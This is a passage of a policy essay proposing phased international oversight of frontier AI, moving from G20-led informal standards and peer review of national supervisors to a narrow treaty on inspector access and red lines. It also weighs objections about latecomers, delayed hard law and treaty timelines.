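1. **Informal standards, from 2027.** A group of leaders, preferably the G20 because it includes the United States and China, creates a task force and gives it a year to write its first standards. Every host country has a seat, and countries without a frontier developer elect several more. The standards cover testing, security, incident reports and the powers that a national supervisor needs, including over internal models.

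2. **Peer evaluation of national supervisors, from 2028.** Teams from other members visit each host country every year. They judge whether its supervisor has the right powers and uses them. They could also give the supervisor a model with a dangerous ability that they have hidden in it, and see whether its testers find it. The body publishes the ratings but keeps details that would help an attacker secret.

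3. **A narrow treaty on access and red lines, with drafting from 2027.** The treaty gives inspectors a right to test models and see certain records, and prohibits a few uses or kinds of system. It leaves test methods and numerical limits to annexes that members can change by tacit acceptance.

Public money should pay for writing the standards. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends this for an American body, but would let companies pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies. That risk is a reason to leave the models with their developers and the detailed results with national institutes, and to send the international body only what its members need to know.

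The treaty should be narrow because broad bans have a poor record. Research reviewed by CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, found that a weapons ban is more likely to work if it clearly defines what it prohibits, and that countries resist banning weapons of proven usefulness. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons fits these findings fairly well, since most states have already renounced such weapons. Countries are more likely to resist a ban on the most capable models, which they want for their military and economic value.

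The organisers of the 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines* left the choice of prohibitions to governments. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, they wanted any agreement to include a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent oversight body. A treaty that repeated the ban on biological weapons would add little unless it also gave somebody the right to check models for whether they can help make such weapons.

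If China or the United States refuses to join the task force, the other members could still apply the first two stages to their own developers and to models sold in their markets. They would learn how to test and evaluate, but the arrangement would not cover a large part of the risk.

### Objections to starting informally

**Early clubs fix the rules for latecomers, as the OECD's tax framework did with its four minimum standards.** A model that the club had approved could also harm countries without frontier developers. Elected seats would give these countries a say from the start, and the founding text could make every standard expire after three years unless the current members, including any newcomers, readopt it. These measures would only partly solve the problem, because the countries that host frontier developers would still have most of the expertise and could refuse to apply a rule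 they disliked.

**Soft law delays hard law.** Once governments have a voluntary standard, they can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem, and companies can argue that a law is unnecessary. The FATF still has no treaty, which is some evidence for this, although most countries have written its standards into binding national law. *International AI Institutions* adds that informal norms can fill the gap when negotiations on stricter rules stall. Delay would be more serious for access, which informal standards can't guarantee between rivals. So work on the treaty should start at the same time as the first standards, and the task force's mandate should set a date for the finished text.

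A treaty would come too late to be relied on alone. If governments began negotiating in January 2027, took two years to agree and then matched the Montreal Protocol's 16 months from signature to entry into force, the treaty would take effect in May 2030. At the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would take until about 2044. Frontier AI could change beyond recognition even by the earlier date.

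A crisis could shorten the process considerably if a text were ready. Chatham House recommends drafting one now and leaving enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments are ready to approve it. This would save time, but governments would have to settle the hardest questions during the crisis. Drafting several options for each question in advance would be better.

Wilkinson and colleagues also found that governments respond best to a crisis when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring, which the first two stages would supply. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, as Syria did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Countries whose laws allowed this could then start admitting one another's testers within weeks of signing.
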